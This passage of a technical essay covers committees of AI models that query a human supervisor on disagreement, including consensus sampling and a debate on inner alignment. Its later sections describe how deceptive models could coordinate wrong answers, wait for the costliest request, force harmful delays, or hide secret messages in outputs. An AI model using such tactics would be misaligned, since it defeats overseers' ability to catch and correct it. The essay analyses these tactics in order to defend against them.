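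The company has to choose ℓ without knowing how often its best model will err. If ℓ is too low, the system may remove the best model. A fixed ℓ also suits short runs better than long ones. A model that is wrong about one request in 1,000 makes about 10,000 errors in ten million requests. With ℓ = 10,000 and eight models, the patient rule could make 10,000 mistakes and 80,007 queries.

### Approximate answers and error rates

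If the models predict numbers, such as the cost of a delivery, even the best one may be slightly off on every input, so counting its errors is pointless. The original KWIK model doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the learner can represent its environment exactly. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, relaxed that assumption to allow some approximation error. They showed that an efficient learner of this kind still leads to an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, but they also found that learning can be substantially slower, even for simple problems.

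A committee of k numerical models can keep its limit of k − 1 queries if the company accepts less accurate answers. Suppose the best model is always within £5 of the true cost. The system queries when the highest and lowest predictions differ by more than £10, then removes every model that was more than £5 off. The true cost can't be within £5 of both extremes, so each query removes at least one model. If the extremes differ by £10 or less, the system answers with their midpoint, which is within £5 of the best model's prediction and so within £10 of the true cost.

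Infinite classes can be much harder. If delivery costs follow a straight line exactly, as a fixed charge plus an amount per kilogram, two answers determine the line. If true costs can be up to £1 above or below the best line, a line through the costs for 10 kg and 11 kg may be about £180 off at 100 kg. The learner then needs more answers, spread over a wider range of weights.

For long runs of yes-or-no questions, a company may prefer to limit the share of actions that are wrong. *SafePredict* (Kocak, Ramirez and colleagues, 2017) gives a method for this that doesn't assume any model is good. The method takes one base predictor and a target error rate ε, and in each round it randomly either acts on the prediction or refuses. It becomes more likely to act if the predictor has been doing well.

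The method compares the base predictor with a dummy that always refuses and receives a fixed penalty of ε per round. The base predictor receives a penalty of 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. After each round, the odds of acting rise or fall exponentially with the difference between the two penalties. With ε = 1%, one error cancels the effect of 99 correct predictions. If the predictor is wrong more than 1% of the time, it therefore accumulates more penalty than the dummy, and the system refuses more and more often.

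Kocak and colleagues proved that, over a long enough run, the error rate among the system's actions is at most ε, whatever the inputs and base predictor are. The bound is looser for shorter runs. If the system starts with even odds and adjusts them at the best speed, its expected error rate for ε = 1% is at most about 2.6% over 10,000 actions and 1.2% over a million. If the base predictor's error rate is below ε, the system refuses only a finite number of times.

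The base predictor can itself be an ensemble, as Kocak and colleagues noted in a revised version of their paper. The company could therefore query all disputed requests and let SafePredict decide whether to act on the unanimous ones. But SafePredict uses only the predictor's past record, so it can't identify which unanimous requests are risky. It also needs the correct answer after every round, even when it acted. And limiting the error rate still allows many mistakes, since 1% of ten million payments is 100,000.

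### How often language models share errors

How common silent failures are depends on how often different models make the same error. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. One covered 71 models on 14,042 questions and the other 349 models on 12,032. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

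On the first leaderboard, Helm, pairs agreed on 60% of these questions on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On the second, hosted by Hugging Face, they agreed on 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Pairs from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and a shared base architecture added about 8 points. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

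These averages don't give the rate of silent failures, because they leave out how often both models are wrong at once. On yes-or-no questions, two wrong models always agree, so the rate depends only on how often that happens. For one striking pair, a model from Google and one from the company Writer, Kim and colleagues report that both were wrong on about 22% of all questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. A committee of these two would have acted on a wrong answer for more than one question in five, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the models.

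In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested whether samples of ordinary writing can show which models will fail together. They compared all 703 pairs of 38 models on ten benchmarks, and each model answered every question five times. Among the pairs of answers with at least one error, they counted how often both models gave the same wrong answer. They corrected this rate for chance, so that 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum.

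To predict this agreement, Tieman and Markou collected the models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space a compression program saved by compressing two models' texts together instead of separately. The program saves more space when the texts have more in common. They adjusted for savings that came only from the texts using the same characters equally often.

Agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar texts and 0.086 for those with the least similar, a drop of 48%. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference by itself, with agreement of 0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the least. After controlling for meaning and the models' accuracy, Tieman and Markou found that less similar texts went with fewer shared errors on all ten benchmarks. The link was fairly weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.22, and on six of the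 benchmarks individually it could have been due to chance.

The correction for chance makes the risk to a committee look smaller than it is. It accounts for how often other models choose each question's wrong answers, so it subtracts some of the agreement on popular wrong answers. But a committee fails silently when all its models choose the same wrong answer. Before the correction, four example pairs gave the same wrong answer in between 2% and 47% of cases.

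Both studies compared models two at a time, but a committee fails silently only when all its surviving models are wrong together. Suppose each model is wrong on 2% of requests. If the errors were independent, two models would both be wrong on 0.04% of requests, and three on 0.0008%. But if half of each model's errors come from requests that mislead every model, such as those that fall under the June policy change, a committee of two or more models would be wrong together on about 1% of requests.

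### Auditing unanimous answers

When the system gets feedback only on request, nobody can tell from its records whether its unanimous answers are right, so someone has to check a random sample of them. If 1% of unanimous answers were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 299 random checks would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 4.95%. So after 299 checks without an error, the company can rule out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence.

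Lower rates require proportionally more checks, about 3,000 for 0.1% and 30,000 for 0.01%. The company can also plan to tolerate one error in the sample, which raises the number of checks for a 1% rate from 299 to 473. It should decide this before the audit starts, because extending the audit only after finding an error gives it two chances to pass and lowers the confidence below 95%.

The officer could also choose payments with a probability proportional to their amount. About 300 clean checks would then show, with the same confidence, that less than 1% of the money had gone to wrong payments. This is more useful if a few large payments make up most of the total.

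An audit covers only the conditions it was done under. Three hundred clean checks in May give no assurance about requests affected by the June policy change, so the officer has to keep checking. If each unanimous payment has a 1% chance of being checked before it goes out, a fraudster who repeats a silent error receives 99 payments on average before one is checked. A model that errs deliberately could do so too rarely for a sample to catch, and wrong answers from the officer would also distort the result.

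Another language model used to check the committee's answers may share the committee's errors. Kim and colleagues tested this by using some models to judge the answers of others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company as the judge.

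When an audit finds an error, the consensus rule removes every surviving model and stops. The patient rule records one error against each model on the list and continues until none are left.

### Choosing how many models, and which

Adding a model to the committee raises the worst-case limit on queries by one under the consensus rule and by ℓ + 1 under the patient rule, but it also makes the committee more likely to include a model that is always right. Suppose a query costs £3 and having no such model would cost the company £50,000. Under the consensus rule, an extra model then justifies the added query if it raises the chance of having a model that is always right by at least 0.006 percentage points. Running the extra model on every request may cost more than the added query.

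But adding models doesn't make it much more likely that one is always right if each errs too often. A model that is right on 99.9% of requests has a 0.0045% chance of getting 10,000 in a row right. With a thousand such models whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is still only about 4%. At 99.99% accuracy, the chance is 37% for one model and 97% for at least one of eight independent models. Shared errors lower the chances for groups of models. For less accurate models, it is more realistic to allow the best one some errors than to expect one to be perfect.

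An extra model needs to be accurate as well as different. A model that answers at random often disagrees with the rest, and the consensus rule usually removes it after its first dispute. But if it happens to be right when all the others share an error, the officer's answer removes the others, and the system follows the random model from then on. The patient rule is safer here because it doesn't discard the others for one error.

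The two studies of language models give some guidance on choosing committee members. Models from different companies and with different architectures share somewhat fewer errors, and Tieman and Markou's text comparison could help narrow down the candidates. But their result is a correlation among existing pairs, and they did not test whether committees built this way make fewer silent errors.

The company can test candidates more directly by running them on the requests where its audits found silent errors and counting how many each gets right. If there are 20 such requests, a candidate that gets 12 right would have turned 12 wrong payments into queries, provided it was still on the list. Before adding a candidate, the company should also run it on every request the officer has already answered and record its errors. Otherwise, the system may have to query the officer again to find errors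 it could have found from the old answers.

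## Noisy answers, probabilities and generated text

So far we have assumed that the finance officer is never wrong. If the officer gives even one wrong answer, the system removes the model that is always right, and may then make mistakes without asking.

Suppose the committee has 20 models, so the system may make up to 19 queries, and the officer has an independent 2% chance of answering each one wrongly. The chance that the correct model survives all 19 is 0.98¹⁹, or about 68%.

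The company could put each query to three officers who work separately, and follow the majority. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them err, which has a probability of about 0.12%. The correct model then survives 19 queries with a probability of about 98%, and the officers give 57 answers in total. Because two matching answers already make a majority, the company could ask the third officer only when the first two differ, which would reduce the average total to about 39 answers.

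Larger committees need only a few more officers per query. With 999 queries, the correct model has a 31% chance of surviving if three officers answer each query, 93% with five, and over 99% with seven.

These figures hold only if the officers' errors are independent. If one officer answers the same query three times, the second and third answers will probably repeat the first. Separate officers can also share an error, for example by all misreading the same clause of the policy. Suppose 1% of requests mislead every officer. Then the correct model has at most a 0.99¹⁹, or about 83%, chance of surviving 19 queries, however many officers answer each one. A fraudster who knows which requests mislead the officers could make this chance much lower by sending one of those first, because the 1% error rate is only an average over requests.

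The patient rule, which keeps each model until the officer has contradicted it ℓ + 1 times, doesn't require the officer's errors to be independent. If the officer gives at most ℓ wrong answers during the run, the correct model stays on the list and the system never acts on a wrong answer of its own. For 20 models and ℓ = 3, the rule takes up to 79 queries. An officer who errs independently 2% of the time has a 93% chance of making at most three errors in 79 answers, so asking three officers per query is better if their errors are independent.

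### Models that predict probabilities

When models predict numbers, the system needs a tolerance, as it did with the delivery costs. The models agree within ε if their highest and lowest predictions differ by at most ε. If one model is exactly right and the supervisor gives the exact number, the system still makes at most k − 1 queries.

In *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem and Its Application to Structure Learning*, Diuk, Li and Leffler (2009) studied a harder case, where the models predict probabilities. They imagined someone who moves to a town with k radio and TV stations. Every morning each station's meteorologist gives a chance of rain, and every evening the newcomer notes whether it rained. One meteorologist always gives the correct chance, but the newcomer doesn't know which. The supervisor here can report only whether it rained, not the probability, so if one meteorologist says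 30%, another says 70% and it rains, neither forecast has been proved wrong.

For a single repeated input, the system can count outcomes. Li and colleagues showed that (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ) flips are enough to learn the bias of a coin to within ε, with a probability of failure of at most δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, that is 185 flips. But an adversary can keep sending new inputs, and each one would need its own 185 queries, so a million possible inputs could require 185 million. Diuk and colleagues therefore compare the meteorologists' records across different days instead of estimating the chance of rain for each kind of day.

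### Removing models on accumulated evidence

The union algorithm, whose members may still be learning, makes at most k − 1 queries beyond those its members need for themselves. It removes a member after a single wrong answer, which would be a mistake if the answers are noisy. In 2008, Li and colleagues left open whether there is a general way to adapt noise-free KWIK algorithms to noise. For the union algorithm, Diuk and colleagues worked out a noisy version from an idea in the same paper:

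1. If any surviving member declines to predict, query, and give the outcome to the members that declined.
2. If all the predictions agree within ε, answer with the midpoint of the highest and lowest.
3. Otherwise, query. For every pair of survivors whose predictions differ by at least ε/2, add one to the pair's count of disagreements, and add each member's squared error to its running total for that pair.
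4. When a pair's count reaches a fixed number m, remove the member with the larger total.

The squared error is (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. If the true chance of rain is p, a meteorologist who predicts q has an average squared error of

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first part is the same for everyone, and the second is zero only for a correct forecast. If the true chance of rain is 30%, the correct meteorologist has an average error of 0.21, and one who predicts 70% has an average error of 0.37. On a rainy day, the correct forecast has the larger error, 0.49 against 0.09. But dry days are more common, and over many disagreements the correct meteorologist's total error is almost certainly lower.

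The number of queries grows only slightly faster than k, even though there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs. When the highest and lowest predictions differ by more than ε, the correct member's prediction can't be within ε/2 of both. Every query in step 3 therefore adds to the count of at least one pair that includes the correct member. There are k − 1 such pairs, and each count stops at m, so step 3 makes at most (k − 1)m queries.

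Diuk and colleagues showed that m of order (1/ε²) ln(k/δ) is enough. The total is then of order (k/ε²) ln(k/δ), plus the members' own queries. If the company halves the tolerance, the system needs about four times as many queries.

The constants matter in practice. For ten members, ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the algorithm's stated constant, m = (128/ε²) ln(k²/δ), is 97,292 disagreements per pair. With nine pairs, that allows 875,628 queries, or about 2,400 years of daily forecasts, whereas nine queries would be enough without noise.

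Nobody optimised this constant, and it can be much smaller if the members have finished learning and one is exactly right. In that case, by Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound for sums of bounded random quantities), the correct member has a chance of at most e^(−mε²/8) of losing to a given rival. Keeping this chance to at most δ/9 for each of the nine rivals requires an m of 4,155. The limit then falls to 37,395 queries, still over a century of forecasts.

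No algorithm can avoid the growth with k and 1/ε². In Diuk and colleagues' lower bound, the adversary arranges the inputs so that the system must eliminate the k − 1 wrong members one at a time. Each elimination is as hard as telling which of two slot machines pays out more often when their payout rates differ by about ε. That takes on the order of 1/ε² plays, and more if the required confidence is high.

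Diuk and colleagues used far smaller values of m in their experiments than the theory requires. They used m = 50 in a simulation of eight computers connected in a ring, where a machine is more likely to fail if its neighbours are down. The agent had to learn which three machines affect each machine's chance of running, so its committee had a member for each of the 56 possible sets of three. In a simulated stock market, they used m = 7, the smallest value with which the agent reliably found the best policy. In both experiments, the agent learned the structure much faster than the previous best method. But the researchers chose these values of m by searching for ones that worked, which a company can't do if it has only one run and mistakes are expensive.

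Comparing models in pairs also helps when the officer sometimes answers yes-or-no questions wrongly. Suppose the system removes a model once the officer has contradicted it in two out of three disagreements with the same other model. For 20 models, this takes at most 19 × 3 = 57 queries. If the officer errs independently 2% of the time, the correct model has about a 98% chance of surviving. Asking three officers about every disputed request gave the same two figures. But here the three answers usually concern three different requests, so a single request that every officer gets wrong can't remove the correct model unless a fraudster sends it repeatedly. However, the company settles each disputed request on a single answer, which is wrong 2% of the time.

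### Questions with several acceptable answers

The consensus rule also requires each question to have only one correct answer. Suppose the company may pay an invoice either today or on its due date. One model outputs "today", another outputs "due date", and the officer chooses "today". The system removes the second model although its answer was acceptable. If the officer instead marks every acceptable answer as correct, the system keeps both models. If their answers were always acceptable but never identical, the system would then query the officer on every request.

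The limit on queries holds again if each model lists every answer it considers acceptable. The system acts if at least one answer is on every surviving model's list, and otherwise queries the officer. The correct model is among the survivors, so any answer on every list is acceptable. When the system queries, the officer gives one acceptable answer, and the system removes the models whose lists don't include it. There is at least one such model, because no answer was on every list. The system therefore makes no mistakes and at most k − 1 queries.

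Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, gave the learner the harder task of producing the list itself. In one of her examples, the learner predicts how a car will move. Physics limits how fast the car can accelerate, but the driver decides whether it does. In another, it predicts the text of a Python program one character at a time. After "2=" at the start of a file, the next character can only be another "=", but after "2==" it could be any of several characters. One could model such cases with probabilities, but Kosoy argues that it isn't always clear what those probabilities mean if the process keeps changing.

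In each round, the learner gives a list of answers and then receives one answer that the correct model allows. The list is right if it includes that answer and contains nothing the correct model rules out. Leaving out the observed answer is an overconfidence mistake, and including one that the correct model rules out is an underconfidence mistake. The learner may never detect an underconfidence mistake, because the observed answer can appear in both the right list and the wrong one.

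These hidden mistakes make majority voting much less effective. Suppose the company has 1,000 suppliers, and exactly one has a contract that requires immediate payment. The company may pay the others now or later. The committee has one model for each supplier that might have this contract, and the system has to list the acceptable options for each invoice.

An invoice arrives from the first supplier. If the system lists both options and the officer pays now, the payment rules out no model, but the list was wrong if this supplier has the special contract. The adversary can repeat the invoice until the system either has made 999 such mistakes or lists only "now". If it lists only "now", the officer pays later, so the system has made a mistake and ruled out only one model. The adversary then moves on to the next supplier. Kosoy showed that the adversary can force 999 mistakes within a million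 rounds. By contrast, the majority rule makes at most nine for a committee of this size when each question has one correct answer and feedback is free.

For any finite committee of k models, the best learner makes at most k − 1 mistakes. This limit applies to mistakes rather than queries because Kosoy's learner has to act every round. Over N rounds with a fixed set of possible answers, another of her algorithms has a mistake limit that grows with √(N log k). For infinite committees, Kosoy found only three possibilities: the number of mistakes stays below a fixed limit, grows roughly as √N, or can equal the number of rounds.

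Square-root growth also appeared in apple tasting, where the learner gets feedback on only one of its two actions. Kosoy proved a connection by showing how to convert any apple-tasting committee into a committee of lists with the same best possible number of mistakes. All of this assumes that one model is always correct. Her preliminary attempts to drop that assumption suggest that the usual methods don't work without it.

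### Consensus sampling

No model could list every acceptable reply to a supplier's email. The company could turn the problem back into yes-or-no questions by having one model write a reply and a committee judge whether it is acceptable. The consensus rule would then need at most k − 1 queries, provided one of the judges is always right.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, 2025) point out that for some harms no such judge can exist. A model can hide a secret message in ordinary text or an image so well that inspecting the output can't reveal it. Some security flaws in long programs may be just as hard to find. Kalai and colleagues therefore look at how likely each model was to write the output. A reply that several models could easily have written is unlikely to carry one model's secret message.

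Their method needs k models that can each write a reply and also calculate the probability of writing any given reply. The company chooses two numbers, s and R. The first is how many models it is willing to assume are safe, although it doesn't need to know which. The second is the maximum number of attempts. For each prompt, the method works like this:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write a reply.
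2. Calculate the probability of that reply under each of the k models.
3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k. Accept the reply with a probability equal to this ratio.
4. If the system rejects the reply, return to step 1. After R rejections, abstain.

The table shows two replies from a committee of three models with s = 2. Real replies have far smaller probabilities, but only their ratios matter.

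| Reply | Probability under each model | Average of the two lowest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three could have written it | 4%, 3%, 2% | 2.5% | 3% | 83% |
| Only one is likely to have written it | 30%, 0.0001%, 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 10% | 0.001% |

The probability of an unsafe reply is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In each attempt, the system writes a given reply with a probability equal to the average over all k models, then accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio in step 3. The product is the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to that reply. This can't exceed the average over the s safest models, since no other choice of s models gives a lower average for that reply. Summing over all unsafe replies and R attempts gives the limit.

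The argument works for any set of unsafe replies, so nobody has to define in advance what counts as unsafe. Suppose the two safest of three models each have a one-in-a-million chance of giving an unsafe reply to some prompt, and the third always gives one. Choosing a model at random produces an unsafe reply about a third of the time. With R = 10, consensus sampling has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing one.

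The case s = 1 is closest to the consensus rule. If each model always gives one fixed answer, the system accepts an answer only when all k models give it. The guarantee then depends only on the safest model. But consensus sampling never removes a model, so with s = 1, a model that always gives a wrong answer can make the sampler abstain on every prompt. The consensus rule removes such a model the first time the officer answers.

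### Why abstentions have no limit

The probability of abstaining on a prompt is exactly

(1 − Z)^R,

where Z is the probability that the system accepts a reply on any one attempt. It depends on how much the models' probabilities overlap. For three models with s = 2, Kalai and colleagues showed that if the two safe models overlap by at least 20%, then Z is at least 10%, whatever the third model does. With ten attempts, the system then abstains at most 35% of the time. To get this below 1%, it needs 44 attempts, which raises the limit on risk from 10 times the safe models' average to 44 times. Kalai and colleagues proved that no other method can improve on this trade between worst-case risk and abstention.

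This formula doesn't depend on earlier prompts. The system learns nothing when it abstains, so it may abstain as often on the millionth prompt as on the first. At a 35% abstention rate, that would be about 350,000 abstentions in a million prompts. Having a person write the missing reply wouldn't prove any model wrong, because even a good model may give that reply a very low probability. The k − 1 limit on queries therefore doesn't apply here, since it requires every query to prove at least one model wrong.

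The risk adds up over many prompts, so a limit of one unsafe reply in 100,000 still allows an average of 100 in ten million. Kalai and colleagues also showed that a reply can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of a secret message, or about 3.5 bits for R = 10. A 67-bit message could therefore leak across about 20 replies.

Consensus sampling was tested on images from three sources. Two were ordinary copies of an open image model, and the third hid a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in every picture. Picking a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one across 30 prompts, but so few trials can't rule out a rate of up to 12%. The system abstained on 37% of prompts with one attempt, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. Given the small sample, these results are consistent with the formula's predictions of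 about 50%, 25%, 13% and 6%.

This was an easy test, because the two safe sources were the same model and so overlapped completely. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary language models may overlap very little, and that the overlap can shrink exponentially as replies get longer. They expect more overlap for short, tightly specified outputs such as chemical formulas. For yes-or-no decisions, overlap is the same as agreement.

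*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) presents a successor, Reliable Consensus Sampling, that never abstains. It makes the same R attempts. If all fail, it takes the rejected replies that came closest to acceptance, up to s of them. For each, it adds up the k − s highest of the k probabilities, then returns the reply with the largest sum.

The limit on risk then has two parts. The first is still R times the average risk of the safest models. The second is (1 − Z)^R times the probability that this last step returns an unsafe reply. The paper argues that the second part becomes negligible as R grows, because Z is always above zero. But if Z is one in a million, a system with ten attempts reaches the last step more than 99.99% of the time. Bringing this down to 37% would take about a million attempts, which would raise the first part to about a million times the safest models' average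 risk.

The last step can also favour an unsafe reply. With three models and s = 2, it compares the shortlisted replies by the highest probability any one model gives them. A malicious model that puts all its probability on one harmful text will therefore win if that text is shortlisted and the two honest models spread their probability over many good ones. When the models hardly overlap, abstaining is what kept such a reply from going out.

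The paper adds a way to learn from unsafe replies. When someone judges a reply unsafe, the system stops using the model that gave it the highest probability for similar prompts. This restores some of the elimination that the consensus rule relies on, but on weaker evidence, because a safe model can happen to give an unsafe reply a higher probability than the others do. The system would then exclude the safe model and keep a worse one.

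## Committees that may contain deceptive models

So far, any adversary has been outside the committee, choosing the requests, but some of the models could also be deceptive. A deceptive model has acquired some goal in training other than answering correctly, and it answers correctly until a wrong answer would serve that goal. One of the payment models might apply the policy perfectly for years, then output "pay" when a request arrives for £2 million to a particular account. Testing it on past requests won't expose it, because on those it gives the same answers as an honest model.

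Here an honest model is one that is right on every input. A harmful act is a mistake the system makes because it followed deceptive models.

### What one honest model guarantees

Suppose a committee has 16 models, of which 15 are deceptive and one is honest. The honest member ensures that the consensus rule makes no mistakes, so there are no harmful acts. A deceptive model that gives a wrong answer only causes a query and its own removal, so the 15 deceptive models can force at most 15 queries in total. In general, if g of the k models are honest, the deceptive ones can force at most k − g queries.

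This holds whatever the deceptive models know and however well they coordinate, even if they know the rule, recognise one another and follow a shared timetable. Acting together can save the officer time, because one query removes all 15 if they give a wrong answer to the same request.

The majority rule gives them far more influence. Suppose the system learns the correct answer after every round, and the deceptive models win ties. They can then divide their wrong answers like this:

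| Disputed request | Models left | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Majority rule | Consensus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | 8 | 8 | Harmful act | Query |
| Second | 8 | 4 | 4 | Harmful act | Query |
| Third | 4 | 2 | 2 | Harmful act | Query |
| Fourth | 2 | 1 | 1 | Harmful act | Query |

The deceptive models cause four harmful acts, the most that the log₂(k/g) limit allows. If ties went against them, they could cause three, with groups of nine, four and two. If feedback came only on request, the majority rule would never remove any models, so the first eight could win every later vote too.

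If one mistake is allowed, a committee of 16 models makes at most five queries and mistakes in total, so the deceptive models could obtain one harmful act and force four queries. The company should value a mistake at the largest loss that one payment could cause, because a deceptive model can wait for the request where a mistake costs most. Using the average loss could make allowing a mistake look worthwhile when it isn't. For 16 models, allowing no mistakes is better once the largest loss exceeds the cost of 11 queries, which is £33 if a query costs £3.

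### What the guarantee leaves out

The consensus rule limits what deceptive models can do, but it doesn't detect them. A model that never dissents stays on the list, so after three years without a query, all 15 deceptive models may still be there. If the company then kept one model at random to save computing time, it would have a 15 in 16 chance of keeping a deceptive one, with no other models left to check it.

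The rule offers no protection if every member is deceptive in the same way, because the system acts on the wrong answer they agree on. If all 16 are deceptive but have different aims, their disputes may remove them one by one until only the most patient is left, and it then controls every decision. Models with similar training may share goals as well as errors, and a random audit of unanimous answers could easily miss a single harmful one.

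The officer must also be able to judge the disputed answer, because a dispute shows that some model is wrong but not which one. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that an overseer more intelligent than the system it oversees may still fail at this, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. For example, a system that writes novels could plagiarise one and reword it enough to defeat a text search. The hidden messages that consensus sampling guards against are another example. If the officer misjudges such a case, the committee permanently loses the honest model.

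Finally, the officer has to reply before the delay does harm. Most payments can wait a day, but a system that controls a vehicle or a power grid may have no safe way to wait. A deceptive model can't make the system act wrongly, but it can force a stop when stopping does the most harm. It would then lose its place on the committee, but one delay may be enough to achieve its goal.

### Predicting human judgements

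Writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, first applied the consensus rule to models that were unreliable but not deceptive. jessicat, who gave the earlier example of 100 experts predicting human answers, noted that a learner that picks its own questions can ask people strange ones that teach it little. A KWIK learner, by contrast, asks only about questions that arise.

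Taylor and colleagues called the general problem inductive ambiguity identification, which means getting a system to notice when its training data don't settle a new case. They illustrated it with an old parable about an army network that seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy one, and the network had learned to measure brightness. A committee with one model for tank type and another for brightness would disagree about an American tank in sunshine, so the system would ask its supervisor. According to the wiki page *inductive ambiguity*, a person might instead describe the difference in words and ask which category was meant. A single reply could then settle how to label many pictures.

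The agenda sought guarantees that a system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period, and KWIK was one of the few frameworks that offered them. But Taylor and colleagues thought much work remained, because KWIK was restricted to simple classes and needed a correct model. The agnostic version allows some approximation error, but its number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear models.

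MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the text of a talk, proposed a weaker assumption called a grain of truth. Let P be the ideal probability distribution over possible rules for answering, and Q the one the system actually has. The assumption is that, for every rule f,

Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k.

A committee of k equally weighted models with one correct member is a special case in which P puts all its probability on the correct model and Q gives that model probability 1/k. Early results suggested that a system could do well under this assumption and avoid catastrophes in at least some settings.

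### An imitation learner that asks

People don't always give the same answer to the same question. As with the rain forecasts, one surprising answer then can't prove a model wrong. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, adapted the consensus idea to this case. Their learner imitates a person, the demonstrator, in an environment that never resets, where a single mistake can change everything that follows. It works like this:

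1. Give each model of the demonstrator a starting weight, and update the weights by Bayes' rule each time the demonstrator acts.
2. Rank the models by weight. Keep each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it, where α is a small number chosen in advance.
3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of these top models gives it, and take the action with that probability.
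4. With whatever probability is left over, query the demonstrator, who then acts.

The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any top model gives it, and queries the supervisor the rest of the time. If three top models put the probability of "pay" at 90%, 80% and 70%, and of "refuse" at 10%, 20% and 30%, the learner pays with a probability of 70%, refuses with 10% and queries with 20%. Consensus sampling with s = 1 also uses the lowest probability, but it learns nothing when it abstains. The learner changes the models' weights after each query, so its queries become rarer.

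As long as the correct model is among the top models, the probability that the learner chooses an action by itself is never higher than the probability that the demonstrator would choose it. If the demonstrator would never take some action, neither will the learner, even if every other model gives that action a high probability.

A deceptive model can still shift the odds between actions the demonstrator might take. Suppose the demonstrator pays half of all invoices at once and half on the due date, and a deceptive model predicts "at once" every time. The lowest probabilities any model in the committee assigns are 50% for "at once" and zero for "due date", so the learner queries half the time. The demonstrator splits those cases evenly, so the chance of immediate payment rises from 50% to 75%. But the first time the demonstrator chooses the due date, the deceptive model's weight falls to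 zero.

The correct model must stay among the top models throughout the run. Cohen and colleagues proved that it does so with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. This holds because 1 divided by the correct model's weight can't rise on average. It starts at 1/w, so the chance that it ever climbs to 1/α is at most α/w. With 16 equally weighted models, w is 1/16, and setting α to 1/1,600 makes the probability at least 99%.

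They also limited how often the learner queries. If A is the number of possible actions, the cubes of the query probabilities over an endless run add up, on average, to at most

A(24/w + 12)/α³.

This doesn't cap the number of queries. If the query probability in round t were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to only about 2.6, but there would be about 2,000 queries in the first million rounds, and the total would grow without bound. The limit is also very loose. For the 16 models and two actions, it is about 3.2 trillion, which would allow a query in every one of the first three trillion rounds. Cohen and colleagues called the dependence on α unfortunate and didn't know whether anyone could improve it.

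The learner did far better in a small simulation. The demonstrator worked for a travel agency and chose restaurants for three fussy clients, who left if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. The learner started with about half a million models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 rounds each, it averaged 487 queries per run, and no client left. Clients made requests in about three of every eight rounds, so the learner queried on roughly 4% of requests. The simulation guaranteed that one model was correct, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that such a guarantee is often infeasible with a real demonstrator. They also offer no general way to estimate w, which the choice of α depends on.

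### Does this solve inner alignment?

The inner alignment problem is that training can select a model that performs well but pursues a goal of its own. The paper's first author, michaelcohen (2021), presented the paper as a solution in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. The post argued that queries would become rare but stay well timed. While deceptive models wait, the learner doesn't need to query. When one of them departs from the demonstrator's behaviour, its disagreement with the correct model triggers a query. A single query is enough to stop it, even if it has many times the weight of the correct model.

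Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked how many queries this would take. He imagined N models, one of them correct, and N decisions. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the bad models recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single bad model objects to the right action. The learner can't tell these cases apart, so it has to query at every disagreement. With equal weights, the number of queries therefore grows as 1/w, as it does for the consensus rule. Christiano expected w to be so small for a realistic model of a person that this number might be unacceptable.

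Cohen accepted the example but thought it unrealistic. Most models would be wrong about ordinary things at first, so early queries would remove many of them. Only the deceptive models that are right about everything else would then remain. To wear out the demonstrator, they would have to err one at a time, but the early ones would lose their influence to benefit the later ones. Christiano replied that a competent deceptive model would avoid any moment when a query was likely, which would spread the errors out. This argument is about how many queries to expect. Under the consensus rule, the timing of the errors can cause a harmful act only if the officer runs out of time and the company starts acting without an answer.

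Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about how many deceptive models there would be. Cohen argued that a deceptive model has to work out the right answer and then decide when to depart from it, so the part that works out the answer should be simpler than the whole. His approach gives simpler models more weight at the start. Christiano answered that part of a program can be more complex than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and run it. If the simplest deceptive model were 100 bits shorter than the correct one, he reasoned, there would be around 2¹⁰⁰ deceptive models simpler than the correct one, because the short one could be padded with extra bits. Padding that never changes an answer wouldn't add queries, since one query removes all the copies. But the copies would still take up weight, so α would have to be lower to keep the correct model among the top models.

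abramdemski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, also doubted that complexity could rule out deception. If the data describe a world full of people with goals, a model needs to represent goals and planning anyway, and a short piece of added code might turn any honest model into a deceptive one.

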